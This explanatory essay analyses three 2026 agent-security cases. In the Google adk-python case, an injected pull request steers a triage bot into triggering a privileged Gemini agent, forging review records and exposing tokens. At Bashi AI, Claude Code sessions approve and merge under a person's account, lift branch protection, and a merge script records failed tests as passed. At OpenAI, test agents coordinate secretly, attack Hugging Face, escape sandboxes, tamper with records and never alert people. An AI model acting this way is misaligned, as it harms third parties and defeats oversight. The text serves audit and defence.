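The second link in Cline's chain was an ordinary program that trusted some files. In a Google repository, an agent could start another agent by posting a comment.

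The repository, adk-python, holds the Python version of Google's Agent Development Kit, which programmers use to build agents. Google's maintainers ran several agents there. Lisichkin reported a flaw in this set-up to Google on 2 June and published it on 3 August in *I'll Just Call You* (2026). He works for Pillar Security, which sells security for AI agents.

One of the agents triaged pull requests from the public. Its three tools let it read the details of a pull request, add a label and post a comment, which is far less than Cline's agent could do. Researchers already knew that the agent was open to prompt injection, because one of them had made it repeat a harmless marker on the live repository. The worst result seemed to be a silly comment. Lisichkin anticipates this objection, "Who cares if an agent comments what we tell it to?", in his abstract for *I'll just call you*, a poster at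 the hacker conference DEF CON 34.

Google had a second group of agents, which used its Gemini model and were reserved for trusted people. A maintainer started one by posting a comment that began with the agent's name, followed by an instruction. A workflow then checked whether the comment's author was an owner, member or collaborator of the repository and, if so, passed the comment to the agent as its prompt.

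Google's team had given the triage agent an ordinary user account, adk-bot, and a personal access token, which lets a program act as the account holder. The team had also made adk-bot a collaborator, a status GitHub displayed beside its comments. If an outsider could get the triage agent to post a comment that began with the Gemini agent's name, the comment would pass the check.

| Step | Account on GitHub's record | Who chose the words |
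|---|---|---|
| Someone opens a pull request with an injection in its description | The outsider's | The outsider |
| The triage agent posts a comment that names the Gemini agent | adk-bot, a collaborator | The outsider |
| The workflow checks the comment's author and starts the Gemini agent | adk-bot, a collaborator | The outsider |
| The Gemini agent comments on and reviews pull requests | github-actions, the repository's automation | The outsider |

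The check established which account had posted a comment, but the maintainers relied on it to establish who had decided what the comment should contain. For a person's account, that is nearly always the account's owner, unless someone has stolen the password. When the account belongs to an agent that reads text from strangers, the agent becomes a confused deputy because a stranger can decide what it posts.

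GitHub has a safeguard that might have broken this chain. When a workflow posts a comment with the temporary token that GitHub issues for each run, the comment does not start further workflows. A comment posted with a personal access token does, because GitHub treats it as the account holder's own. Google's team gave the agent a user account, which also exempted it from this safeguard.

Lisichkin tested the chain on a copy of the set-up, using his own accounts. At first the model ignored his injection and followed the project's contribution guidelines, as its operators had told it to. It complied when he reworded the request as a routine step under those guidelines, which made it as hard to notice as the false sentence in the invoicing example. In his copy, the triage agent's comment started the Gemini agent, which then followed the instruction.

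The evidence for the first link comes from the live repository, and the evidence for the others comes from a close copy. This is good evidence that the flaw was real, and Google accepted the report, but it does not show that anyone suffered harm. OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), an entry with AI-generated text in a monitor of AI incidents, classifies the case as an incident on the grounds that the harm was more than potential. The monitor's other category, "hazard", seems to fit a researcher's demonstration better. Pillar's article calls this the first real-world case of one agent exploiting another in production, while its DEF CON abstract makes the safer claim that it is "one of the first" documented paths of this kind.

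### How a false record of review could have come about

The Gemini agent's token could not add code to the repository, but it could write to issues and pull requests. These permissions covered editing other people's comments, submitting reviews and dismissing other people's reviews. Google had meant the agent to use only a limited set of GitHub tools, but nobody had restricted its built-in tools, so it could also run commands. An attacker could use the agent to copy the token and then do everything the token allowed.

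Lisichkin's scenario starts much like the xz attack. The attacker makes honest contributions until the maintainers recognise the name, then opens a pull request that combines a useful fix with malicious code. A collaborator looks at it and asks a maintainer for a review. The attacker now opens a second pull request, which contains the injection. The agents read the second pull request, but the attacker's instructions are about the first, and its page changes as follows:

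- The collaborator's comment, which the attacker has rewritten, now praises the change and asks for an automated check.
- The automation account confirms the request and posts a favourable review, which GitHub displays as an approval.
- The request for a maintainer's review disappears, and the label "approved" replaces the one that asked for a review.

A maintainer who opened the page would think that a colleague liked the change and that the automated reviewer had found no problems, though neither would have made that assessment. Lisichkin staged the whole sequence in a test repository. An earlier pull request on the live repository showed that the automation account could submit an approving review.

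A record like this is persuasive because several parties appear to have written it. Suppose a maintainer has found that sound changes get a colleague's approval five times as often as bad ones, and that the same is true of approval by the automated review. If the two judgements are independent, sound changes get both approvals 25 times as often as bad ones. But an attacker with the token can produce both approvals every time. The attacker's changes then have both at least as often as sound changes do, so having both is no evidence that a change is sound rather than the attacker's.

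### The same flaw in newer automation

Within days of Lisichkin's discovery, Google's maintainers added agents built with Antigravity, another Google toolkit, to the repository. One workflow analysed issues as soon as an outsider opened or edited them, and it could post its analysis as adk-bot. A second workflow wrote code to fix an issue and opened a pull request when a collaborator, member or maintainer posted a particular command as a comment.

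An attacker could therefore open an issue that led the first agent to post the command. The second workflow would accept the command because adk-bot was a collaborator. This would let a stranger get a task written, authorised and carried out with no maintainer involved until someone looked at the resulting pull request.

The second agent also ran in an environment with more valuable credentials, including adk-bot's long-lived token and a key to a Google Cloud account. Google's developers had put a filter between the agent and the shell, written in ordinary code, that allowed only two programs. David C recommends this kind of limit, but this one did not cover everything the agent could do, and Lisichkin found three ways past it. He showed that an injected issue could let an attacker steal the token.

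It is uncertain how much the thief could have done with it. Lisichkin says he could not tell from public information whether adk-bot's token allowed changes to the main branch. Google later confirmed that the cloud key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for AI models, within a project reserved for managing GitHub. Google also rated the impact as reduced, because code must pass an internal import and review before entering its codebase. Lisichkin had reported the second flaw on 5 June. The affected workflows were gone by 2 July, and Google confirmed the fix on 21 July.

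A pull request from the same week suggests why the flaw came back so easily. On 5 June, an outside contributor to adk-python proposed in *security* (DevVaibhav07, 2026) that three of the public workflows check their users' status the same way the Gemini workflow did. This would have stopped strangers from triggering those agents directly, but it would also have made the agents much less useful, since they existed to deal with strangers. The proposal left the Gemini workflow's own check unchanged, so adk-bot would still have passed it. The proposal describes that check as the correct pattern, which was largely true for human accounts. adk-bot was the first agent to respond, thanking the contributor and asking for a signed licence agreement and a testing plan.

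### Google's reply and Pillar's diagnosis

On 9 July, Google's reward panel decided that the first report did not qualify for payment. The panel wrote that the attacker could tamper with a pull request, but a maintainer would still have to merge it, because Google does not merge changes automatically after a bot's review. The programme does not pay for supply-chain attacks that depend on deceiving a person. Google credited Lisichkin on its honourable mentions page and made the repository more secure. Google had not yet decided on a reward for the second report when he published.

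Google was right that the attacker still needed a person to merge the code, since nothing in the first report let an agent do it. But this safeguard is limited, because that same person would have read the forged record. A maintainer who read the code afresh would have had a good chance of finding the malicious part, but one who skimmed it because a colleague and a bot had apparently approved it would have added another approval without an independent review. Google has not published how its maintainers use such records, so it is hard to know which is more likely.

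Lisichkin argues that each piece of the system was defensible in isolation but that "the compromise lived in the seams", where one agent could trigger another and several modest permissions added up to a large one. He credits the required human review and the separation of duties with keeping the flaw from compromising the repository.

The quick return of the flaw supports Lisichkin, since new agents with new code had the same problem as soon as Google connected them in the same way. But his claim that the parts were sound goes too far. Someone who looked at adk-bot alone could have asked why an agent that reads strangers' text needed a collaborator's account, and the Gemini agent's missing tool limits were a fault in one configuration file. Lisichkin criticises both choices himself. Pillar has a commercial reason to tell companies that checking their agents one at a time is inadequate, but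 the evidence from these two repositories supports that claim.

### Why the human step held in only one case

The gap between what an agent may do and what an attacker can do through it has a simple description. Draw an arrow from *X* to *Y* whenever the output of *X* can start *Y* or supply something that *Y* runs. Write own(*X*) for the permissions that *X* holds itself. Then

reach(*X*) = the union of own(*Y*) for *X* and every *Y* that a path of arrows leads to from *X*.

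For Cline's triage agent, own(*X*) consisted of reading code and writing to issues, while reach(*X*) included publishing to three software stores. For Google's, own(*X*) consisted of reading, labelling and commenting on pull requests, while reach(*X*) included rewriting a colleague's comment and approving a change. reach(*X*) is an upper limit because an attack can fail at any arrow, as Lisichkin's first attempts did. Operators normally set permissions by looking at own(*X*), which made a risky agent look harmless in both repositories.

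Human approval limits the damage only if every path to the sensitive action requires it. Cline required approval for production releases, but the nightly credentials allowed publishing without it, so whoever published the package didn't have to deceive a maintainer. In the first Google flaw, every known path to the main branch required a maintainer to merge the change, so an attacker had the harder task of misleading someone who could look at the code. Whether the second flaw allowed an attacker to bypass human approval depends on what adk-bot's token permitted.

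The two cases are not a fair test of human review, because someone attacked Cline, but no known attacker has tried a forged review record on Google's maintainers. Lisichkin did send Google a log of other people's injection attempts on the repository. The merge step was in the right place, but nobody knows whether the person there would have noticed a forged record.

Anyone who looked closely at the forged page could have seen that a bot had written the review, but that clue is missing when agents approve changes through a person's own account.

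## A start-up where agents approved changes under a person's name

Bashi AI, a London start-up, gave its coding agents no accounts of their own. The agents opened, approved and merged pull requests through the GitHub accounts of the company's three-person engineering team, so an agent's approval looked exactly like a person's. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026), the company's technical lead, worked out how often agents had approved pull requests under his name.

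The company builds software that extracts figures from a borrower's confidential documents and drafts a memo for analysts at credit funds, who make the lending decision. The team created its code repository on 21 July 2026 and had merged 786 pull requests by 16 October. A bot that updates outside packages opened 63 of them. Manji attributes 657 of the remaining 723 to agents. Of those 657, 229 carry a marker, such as a line naming an agent as co-author, and 428 came from his own account without one. He included the unmarked ones because agents opened nearly all his pull requests, which saved transcripts confirm for 330 of the 342 he could check. The last 66 came from the two other engineers and have no marker, but those engineers also used agents and marked the results inconsistently.

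### The sessions and their accounts

All the agents were sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Manji ran many at once, in four roles:

- The orchestrator kept the list of active work, wrote instructions for other sessions, combined their changes and ran the merges.
- The project-management session gave the engineers' pull requests a preliminary review, drafted messages for Manji and submitted approvals.
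- Each lane session owned one piece of work, such as a feature, in its own copy of the code.
- Workers were agents that another session started for a single step.

Every session began with written instructions and ended with a written handoff. Manji set the priorities and either decided whether to accept changes or delegated that decision.

All of Manji's sessions used his GitHub account, which could open, review and merge pull requests and change the rules for merging. The engineers' sessions used the engineers' accounts. When a lane session finished a change, it opened a pull request in Manji's name, an engineer's account approved it, and the orchestrator merged it in Manji's name. When an engineer opened a pull request, the project-management session reviewed and approved it and the orchestrator merged it, both in Manji's name. An engineer's change could go through all these steps without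 Manji looking at it.

### Why the company needed the approvals

Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside accountant examines a service company's controls, because prospective clients wanted to know how it protected their documents. The audit criteria come from AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Criterion CC8.1 in AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) covers changes to software, and requires a company to authorise, document, test, approve and implement them in a way that meets its objectives. Its "points of focus" include approval before a change goes live and a process for emergencies, but a company does not have to address every point. AICPA revised these points in 2022 but not the criteria, according to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services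 Criteria* (2022).

CC8.1 does not explicitly require a second person to approve a change. The accounting firm Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* reads the 2022 revision as stressing that nobody should approve or test their own work, but the new points EY lists for changes cover only software patches and resilience. Further revisions are coming, and KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* expects them to include AI.

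A company therefore has some freedom to choose its evidence. Bashi AI chose to show that someone other than the author had approved every change to its main branch and every release to customers, and that each had passed a required test. GitHub can enforce this through branch protection, a setting that blocks merges into a chosen branch until they meet stated conditions. Bashi AI also set GitHub to dismiss an approval whenever the author later added to the pull request.

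### Recomputing the rule

Manji checked GitHub's records of each merge himself instead of assuming that branch protection had worked. Each saved version of a pull request is a commit with its own identifier. For a pull request with last commit *h*, merged at time *t*, the merge meets the rule if both of these hold:

1. An account other than the author's approved *h* before *t*, and this was that reviewer's latest review and still stood at the merge.
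2. Of the test runs on *h* that started before *t*, the most recent one succeeded and finished before *t*.

These conditions exclude approvals of an earlier version and tests that passed only after the merge. GitHub returns only the latest attempt at a test by default, so a successful rerun could hide an earlier failure. Manji therefore retrieved every attempt. The calculation took about a thousand read-only requests, few enough for a company to repeat it regularly.

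| Period in 2026 | Merges, excluding the bot's | Met the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up: 21 July to 27 September | 391 | 103 |
| Transition: 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 |
| Enforced, into the main branch: 3 to 16 October | 263 | 263 |
| Enforced, into other branches: 3 to 16 October | 10 | 4 |

The figure for the set-up period is low because the rules still let administrators merge without an approval, and they usually did. Of the 391 merges, 379 had passed the test. From 3 October, every merge into the main branch followed the rule, which is what an auditor would hope to see.

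### Who acted and who decided

Manji then looked at whose approvals those 263 merges relied on.

| Account that opened the pull request | Account that gave the valid approval | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| Manji's | An engineer's | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
| An engineer's, with agent markers on the change | Only Manji's | 57 |
| An engineer's, without agent markers | Only Manji's | 14 |

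For the 71 merges in the last two rows, 27% of the total, an agent session had submitted the only valid approval. Manji's transcripts are strong evidence of this. Between 28 September and 16 October, his account approved 86 pull requests other than the bot's, and the transcripts contain a session's approval command for all 86. He checked a random 15 of these matches by hand and found them all correct. In 57 of the 71 merges, an agent had also worked on the change itself, though GitHub displayed one colleague approving another's work.

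It is much less clear who made the decisions. Manji had decided to accept some of these changes himself and had a session submit the approval. In other cases, he left the decision to a session he had told to review the change adversarially. He kept no record of which was which, and both cases look the same in GitHub's records, so a person could have decided any number of the 71 approvals, from none to all. The study therefore shows that nobody can now establish who made the decisions, not that all 71 approvals lacked a human decision.

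This is still a serious gap, because separation of duties is about decisions. An approval that would look the same whether or not a second person considered anything is no evidence that one did. Manji has no source for the decision to accept a change, although he can trace most of the other steps. Markers and commands show that agents prepared changes, the transcripts contain the sessions' reviews, and GitHub's records and the transcripts together show how approvals and most merges happened.

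The remaining 192 merges are not a clean human comparison group, because Manji had transcripts only from his own machine and could not check whether agents submitted the engineers' approvals. One engineer told him that agents drafted those reviews. At least 71 merges therefore relied on an approval that an agent submitted.

The same gap affects research on public repositories. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) classified 29,585 pull requests, mostly from mid-2025, from projects that use coding agents. They concluded that people kept almost all the authority to merge. Automated accounts carried out only 54 merges, and a person had reviewed 33 of those changes first. Chung and Hassan treat the other 21, which have no recorded review, as the most that agents could have merged on their own authority. They also point out that logs record who executed a merge but not who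 decided on it.

However, they recognise agents by the account's type or by words such as "bot" or "claude" in its name. Manji's account made 317 of the 332 non-bot merges between 28 September and 16 October, and agent sessions directly issued or scheduled at least 286 of them. Chung and Hassan's method would probably have counted all 317 as human. Their figure of 21 is therefore an upper limit only if agents never merge through people's accounts, which they cannot confirm from their data. Their broader conclusion may still be right for the projects and the period they studied.

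Since September an agent has also been able to approve changes on GitHub under its own name. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let Copilot give approvals that count towards a required number. The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. A company that turns it on delegates part of the decision to an agent, but anyone reviewing the approvals later can see which ones came from Copilot. Bashi AI's arrangement delegated a similar task but left no such record on GitHub.

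### Agents that switched the rule off

Manji's account could change branch protection, so every session that used the account could too. On 25 September, one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session lifted the extension, worked with its workers to merge nine pull requests, and then restored it. None of the ten pull requests merged that day had an approval.

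On 29 September, the second day the rule was supposed to apply, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. From 30 September, during an emergency security fix, the agents ran scripts that lifted the rule for administrators before each merge and restored it straight afterwards. That week, 17 merges into the main and production branches broke the rule. Thirteen of them were approved later, and the other four never were.

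Manji describes these as deliberate exceptions, and the team had recorded the emergency, so they are not evidence that agents were trying to escape oversight. AICPA's points of focus allow for urgent changes, and he expects an auditor to judge a late approval under a recorded emergency procedure less harshly than a missing one. But every change to branch protection he found in the transcripts came from an agent session, although the transcripts would not include changes a person made on GitHub's website. A rule that requires approvals does not really bind an agent that can change the number required, which is the regress that worried Saltzer and Schroeder.

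### Failed tests recorded as passed

With branch protection lifted, the team depended on its merge script to check the tests. On 1 October someone or something re-ran a failed job, and the script then read the pull request's overall status instead of the result of the required test on the last commit. The script treated the tests as passed and merged four pull requests, and the team's change log recorded all four as passing. The required test had failed for three of them and had not started for the fourth when it was merged.

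The harm may have been small, because the test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch that day. The false entries in the log are a bigger concern for a task loop, since a later session or an auditor could rely on them. The team has since changed the script to read the result of the required test on the last commit, and branch protection now provides a second check independent of the script.

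### Seven merges in 58 seconds

Branch protection covered only the main and production branches. Agents often split a large change into a stack, a chain of pull requests in which each builds on the branch of the one below and only the bottom one targets the main branch. On 14 October, one engineer's account approved a stack of eight pull requests that redesigned part of the product's interface. It approved all eight within about ten minutes, with a written review of several hundred characters for each.

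The orchestrator then merged the upper seven, from the top down, with a single command. Each merge added a commit to the pull request below, so six of the seven were merged with an approval that referred to an older version and before the required test had run on the new one. The seven merges took 58 seconds. The tests on the six altered versions started between 8 and 11 minutes later, and all passed.

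This broke no rule, because the company had deliberately exempted working branches from the control and meant to check the combined result. That check worked when the merges altered the bottom pull request. GitHub dismissed the request's approval, the engineer's account approved the new version about half an hour later, and the change reached the main branch only after the test passed.

The record does not show how closely the engineer reviewed the final change, which covered 1,325 lines in 56 files. The engineer had already approved the pieces, and may have examined the whole again or relied on the earlier reviews. Manji also notes that the history shows seven merges by the technical lead, six of them with approvals of outdated versions, although an agent planned and carried out all seven.

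### Approvals of versions that had changed

Approvals went out of date on protected branches too. Between 28 September and 16 October, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals on 84 of the 332 non-bot pull requests (about a quarter) because new commits followed them. Reviewers re-approved 83 of the 84 before they were merged. The exception was a release that the team merged during the security emergency and approved five hours later.

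Dismissing old approvals guards against a difference between what a reviewer examined and what runs, like the one in the SolarWinds attack. The working branches lacked this safeguard, so their old approvals still appear valid, and anyone who simply counts approvals would include them.

The protection takes up reviewers' attention. In 29 of the 106 dismissals, the new commit only brought the pull request up to date with the main branch. One of the engineers said that approving an unchanged diff again took "close to zero effort". Quick approval is sensible for these harmless updates, but another 26 dismissals followed new work on top of the approved version, and in the other 51 the author had rewritten the pull request's history. A reviewer used to approving again quickly may not notice which kind of update has arrived.

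### Written corrections

On 19 August, a worker instructed only to do research and write a report merged two pull requests and opened a new one to replace another. Its report did not mention this, so the team learned of it from a routine query. The incident shows that the worker had no safeguard against merging other than its instructions. It does not show that Bashi AI's agents usually broke their instructions, and Lin found that Cursor's agents followed theirs strictly.

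Manji turned mistakes like this into standing corrections, which he kept in files for later sessions to read. He wrote 45 between 21 September and 8 October. The team built mechanisms that fully enforced 3 of them and partly enforced 7, and the other 35 existed only as text. The split is approximate, because a model helped sort the corrections and nobody repeated the sorting. But even if the split were off by a lot, most of the corrections would still depend on a session receiving the file and following it.

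Once branch protection stayed on for everyone, it enforced the approval rule, and no unapproved change entered the main branch. It still could not have stopped a session from merging an approved change against its instructions, because the session and its operator shared an account.

### When a review changed something

GitHub's records contain little evidence of how closely anyone read the code. Reviewers asked for changes on 18 of the 344 pull requests merged from 28 September onward, or 5.2%, compared with 2.7% before. Manji therefore asked the two engineers, whom he calls E1 and E2, five questions. When he asked them to rate whether they read and understood every changed line of agents' pull requests, E1 gave 3 out of 5 and E2 gave 4.

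E1 described using agents to read the change, run the tests and draft the review. E1 then checked their findings, read the exact text that would appear under E1's name and decided whether to post it. By E1's account, a person made the decision. But a person who checks only what an agent found may miss the same problems the agent missed.

Both engineers said that reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside it. E1 ran one test five times on an agent's pull request and saw it fail three times, although the automatic checks had passed "by luck". The fix went in before the merge. E2 found reviews useful for trying boundary values, the extreme inputs where programs often fail, but said a review added little when E2 "read the diff on its own, like a model would".

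Two people's recollections are weak evidence, and Manji is their manager, but their answers fit the invoicing example, where reading the login service's code would have exposed the false claim. A second run of the tests or a set of real financial data can expose false claims in the same way.

Even a useful review can fail to affect the merge. Just after the study's cutoff, E1 approved two pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded both as ordinary approvals. Manji's account merged both without the fix, and E1 later opened a separate pull request to fix one of them. E1 could have made the condition binding by requesting changes instead of approving.

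### What an auditor or an attacker would find

By 16 October, 43 of the 71 merges had reached production, where Manji expects an auditor to look. Under AICPA's definitions, a type 2 SOC 2 report includes the auditor's tests of how well the controls worked over a period. An auditor who tested these 43 merges only against GitHub's records would find a valid approval for each and would probably assume it was Manji's. No auditor has yet done so. Manji intends to disclose the agents' role in the company's description of its system. He also plans to give the agents their own identities and to use stricter GitHub settings, but three days after the study ended the agents were still using his account.

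The study covers one company, one repository and three people, and full enforcement lasted two weeks. Manji ran the agents, chose which incidents to record and used Claude to help analyse the data and write the paper. The counts of merges that met the rule are the most reliable part because they come from GitHub's records by a stated procedure, and he plans to release the scripts. The explanations for the failures are weaker because they rely on transcripts and a change log that agents helped write and that contained the four false test results. The 27% depends on how one manager divided his work, so there is no reason to expect the same share elsewhere.

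Manji describes no attacker, so the study cannot show how often a manipulated decision would have got through. The repository was private, so a stranger could not have posted an issue there, as someone did at Cline, but a web page or an outside package could also carry an injected instruction to a session. The account a session used at Bashi AI could already approve an engineer's change, merge it and switch off the rule, so an attacker who misled the session would not have needed an indirect route like Cline's shared cache.

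## The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents organised work among themselves

Manji had given the agents at Bashi AI their roles, but nobody designed the task loop that agents at OpenAI formed in July 2026. OpenAI was running a security test with tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other, and by 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran code on dozens of its servers. Agents also broke out of their test environments, and some tampered with the records of what they had done.

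The fullest account of how the agents organised the work is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI going through messages and transcripts. OpenAI published its own account the same day, 26 August, in a technical report and a summary titled *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

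### A request for help

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve hidden data. Its developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited that way. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. By those figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

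About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate. Nearly all the others ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same internal service, and left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

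Agents had built other such boards during training since May, and OpenAI had erased one only days earlier, as a side effect of rebuilding the service after an outage.

### How agents proposed and took up work

The next morning, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. It called itself PHASEONE, followed by a suffix that OpenAI redacted. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and PHASEONE began assigning work. METR estimates that it wrote about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Recipients often passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received a task that traced back to PHASEONE.

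Other agents wrote the remaining nine-tenths of the assignments, and any agent could start a project. One agent proposed a way to learn how the test was scored after an agent's own run had ended. Several agents that were nearly out of budget tried it, and then interest faded. PHASEONE later read their reports, made the project a priority and put a series of agents in charge of it. Results led to new tasks much as they did in Cursor's swarm, but people had set the goal for that swarm.

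PHASEONE appointed some agents as "recruiters". According to METR, several long-running agents held this role, which involved finding agents with little budget left and persuading them to run experiments that could ruin those agents' chances of passing. It did not involve enlisting others to attack Hugging Face. One agent agreed to such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it had no score left to lose and that the result would "save hundreds". The reluctant agent decided to keep its promise, but METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

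### From a question to an attack

The attack began on 9 July, when the board's founder found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that looked useful and asked whether anyone had credentials for the site. A day later, an agent found and posted credentials that their owners had exposed on the internet. Early on 11 July, the same agent discovered a weakness in Hugging Face's systems. A second agent reproduced the result, and a third dropped its own project, posted an alert and set up a place to organise the work. Coordinators then assigned agents to "lanes". More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined in.

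METR had AI analysts read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag their stated reasons for joining. An agent could give more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Infrastructure or credentials to share | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
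| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software under test | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these tags carefully. If they are roughly right, an agent that ignored every instruction from its peers would still have had most of these reasons to join. A peer's result had made the attack look useful, and that seems to have been enough for most agents to join.

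### What agents checked

Agents often tested each other's technical claims. Within an hour of the board's founding, one agent said it could work out the answer to any task in the test. Another later extracted the real answer from its own target and confirmed that it matched the worked-out answer. When agents proposed a theory about why their machines kept resetting, others reported counterexamples and the theory lost support.

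These checks established whether a method worked, but nobody caught the false belief behind the project. Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents had a universal cheat within four hours. They could have submitted their answers and passed, but the published paper on ExploitGym had led them to believe that a scorer would also examine how they had obtained an answer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The founder passed the belief to PHASEONE as a fact, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past the nonexistent check. OpenAI concluded that none of this work improved their scores.

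The belief had the same effect as the customer's false sentence in the invoicing example, although nobody meant to deceive anyone. Agents based their work on it because it came from a reasonable source and they couldn't see the scorer. Someone at OpenAI could have corrected it in one line.

### Holds, vetoes and signatures

The agents also developed approval rules. They used HOLD to tell others to wait, VETO to block a proposal and GO to release it, and they assigned owners to shared resources. Sometimes the rules worked well. When a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond, a teammate looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file only after nobody objected. The owner later thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent went ahead with a riskier proposal after giving the others about 40 seconds to veto it, which was too short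 to be much of a check.

On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign messages cryptographically. By the end of the day at least 19 had posted keys, and they had signed 429 messages. METR found one agent that seems to have acted on a signed message without verifying the signature. Even a valid signature showed only which agent had sent an instruction, much as GitHub's record showed only that adk-bot had posted a comment, and not whether the sender had the right to give the instruction.

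No agent on the board had authority from OpenAI to approve anything. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not permit it. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the post as the authorisation it lacked and carried on.

### Objections, and the people nobody asked

A few agents refused to take part. METR describes one that recognised the activity as malicious and did not join in. OpenAI quotes others and reports that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

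In the clearest case of a successful objection, an agent wanted to email a dataset's owner to request access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed the email as social engineering, meaning an attempt to manipulate a person, and the first agent dropped the idea. The objecting agent was itself deeply involved in the attack, which continued. METR found that ethical concerns only rarely limited what agents did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

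METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six, less than 0.5%, in which an agent considered telling a person. None of these agents tried to. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it, and none looked for a way. Others took their concerns to the board, as if it were the proper authority. This may be partly because an automated test has no user waiting to answer questions. But a company that wants agents to raise concerns probably has to give them a way to do so.

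### Steering without an outside attacker

OpenAI's agents were steered by the goal of passing a test that was often impossible, and by other agents with the same goal, whereas the danger in the Cline and adk-python cases was that a stranger's text would steer an agent. OpenAI thinks that training contributed. It had taught its models to delegate and share information through an official tool, and in rare cases they learned to collaborate through channels it had not provided. One training run for the research model had also rewarded this behaviour, and the more serious forms became more common as the run went on.

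Lowering an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the message it is reading, as in the rule David C cites, is a defence against prompt injection. It would have done little here, because the writers on the board were other test agents with much the same privileges. The agents were also poor reviewers of each other, because nearly all were copies of one model, were working toward the same result and read the same messages. Agreement among hundreds of them was therefore much weaker evidence than it looked.

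### What OpenAI changed

People at OpenAI had several chances to intervene. One team noticed message-board activity in late May. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the shared service as a message board, and on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop the run. After the outage in early July, those leading the response did not understand the board's significance, and testing resumed on 7 July.

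The attack wound down for reasons unrelated to the agents' own rules. Early on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Other agents later attacked OpenAI's own systems, and the company began shutting down the tests on 19 July.

OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its test environments. It now requires automated monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and testing where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The default on 27 June was the opposite, and the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

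OpenAI is training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and to ask for clarification or stop when a task is broken. Training them to ask or stop probably addresses more of what happened in July, because impossible tasks led agents to the board and only a quarter of METR's sample cited an assignment or division of labour.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but it is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight. An alert would also have helped only if the response had been better than the one in June. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents.

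### What the investigators could not see

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the earlier message boards in training, the later attack on OpenAI's systems, the quality of its safeguards and how the behaviour arose. The investigators could not run the research model, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders influenced how it wrote the report.

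A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blames OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and calls for the kind of access that US transport-accident investigators have. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has also asked for more access, so that outside experts can run the models involved and analyse their training data.

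Wider access to transcripts improved the investigation. OpenAI selected the first 285 or so, which covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. The final set of about 1,300 covered a little over 90% of activity on the main board, so the account of what happened there is unlikely to have large gaps.

The reliability of the analysis is a bigger worry. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. These agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. For example, when an agent had opened a malicious pull request at Hugging Face, an analysis agent suggested that this might be less concerning than it seemed because the board had approved it. The investigators caught this error, but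 they expect that others remain.

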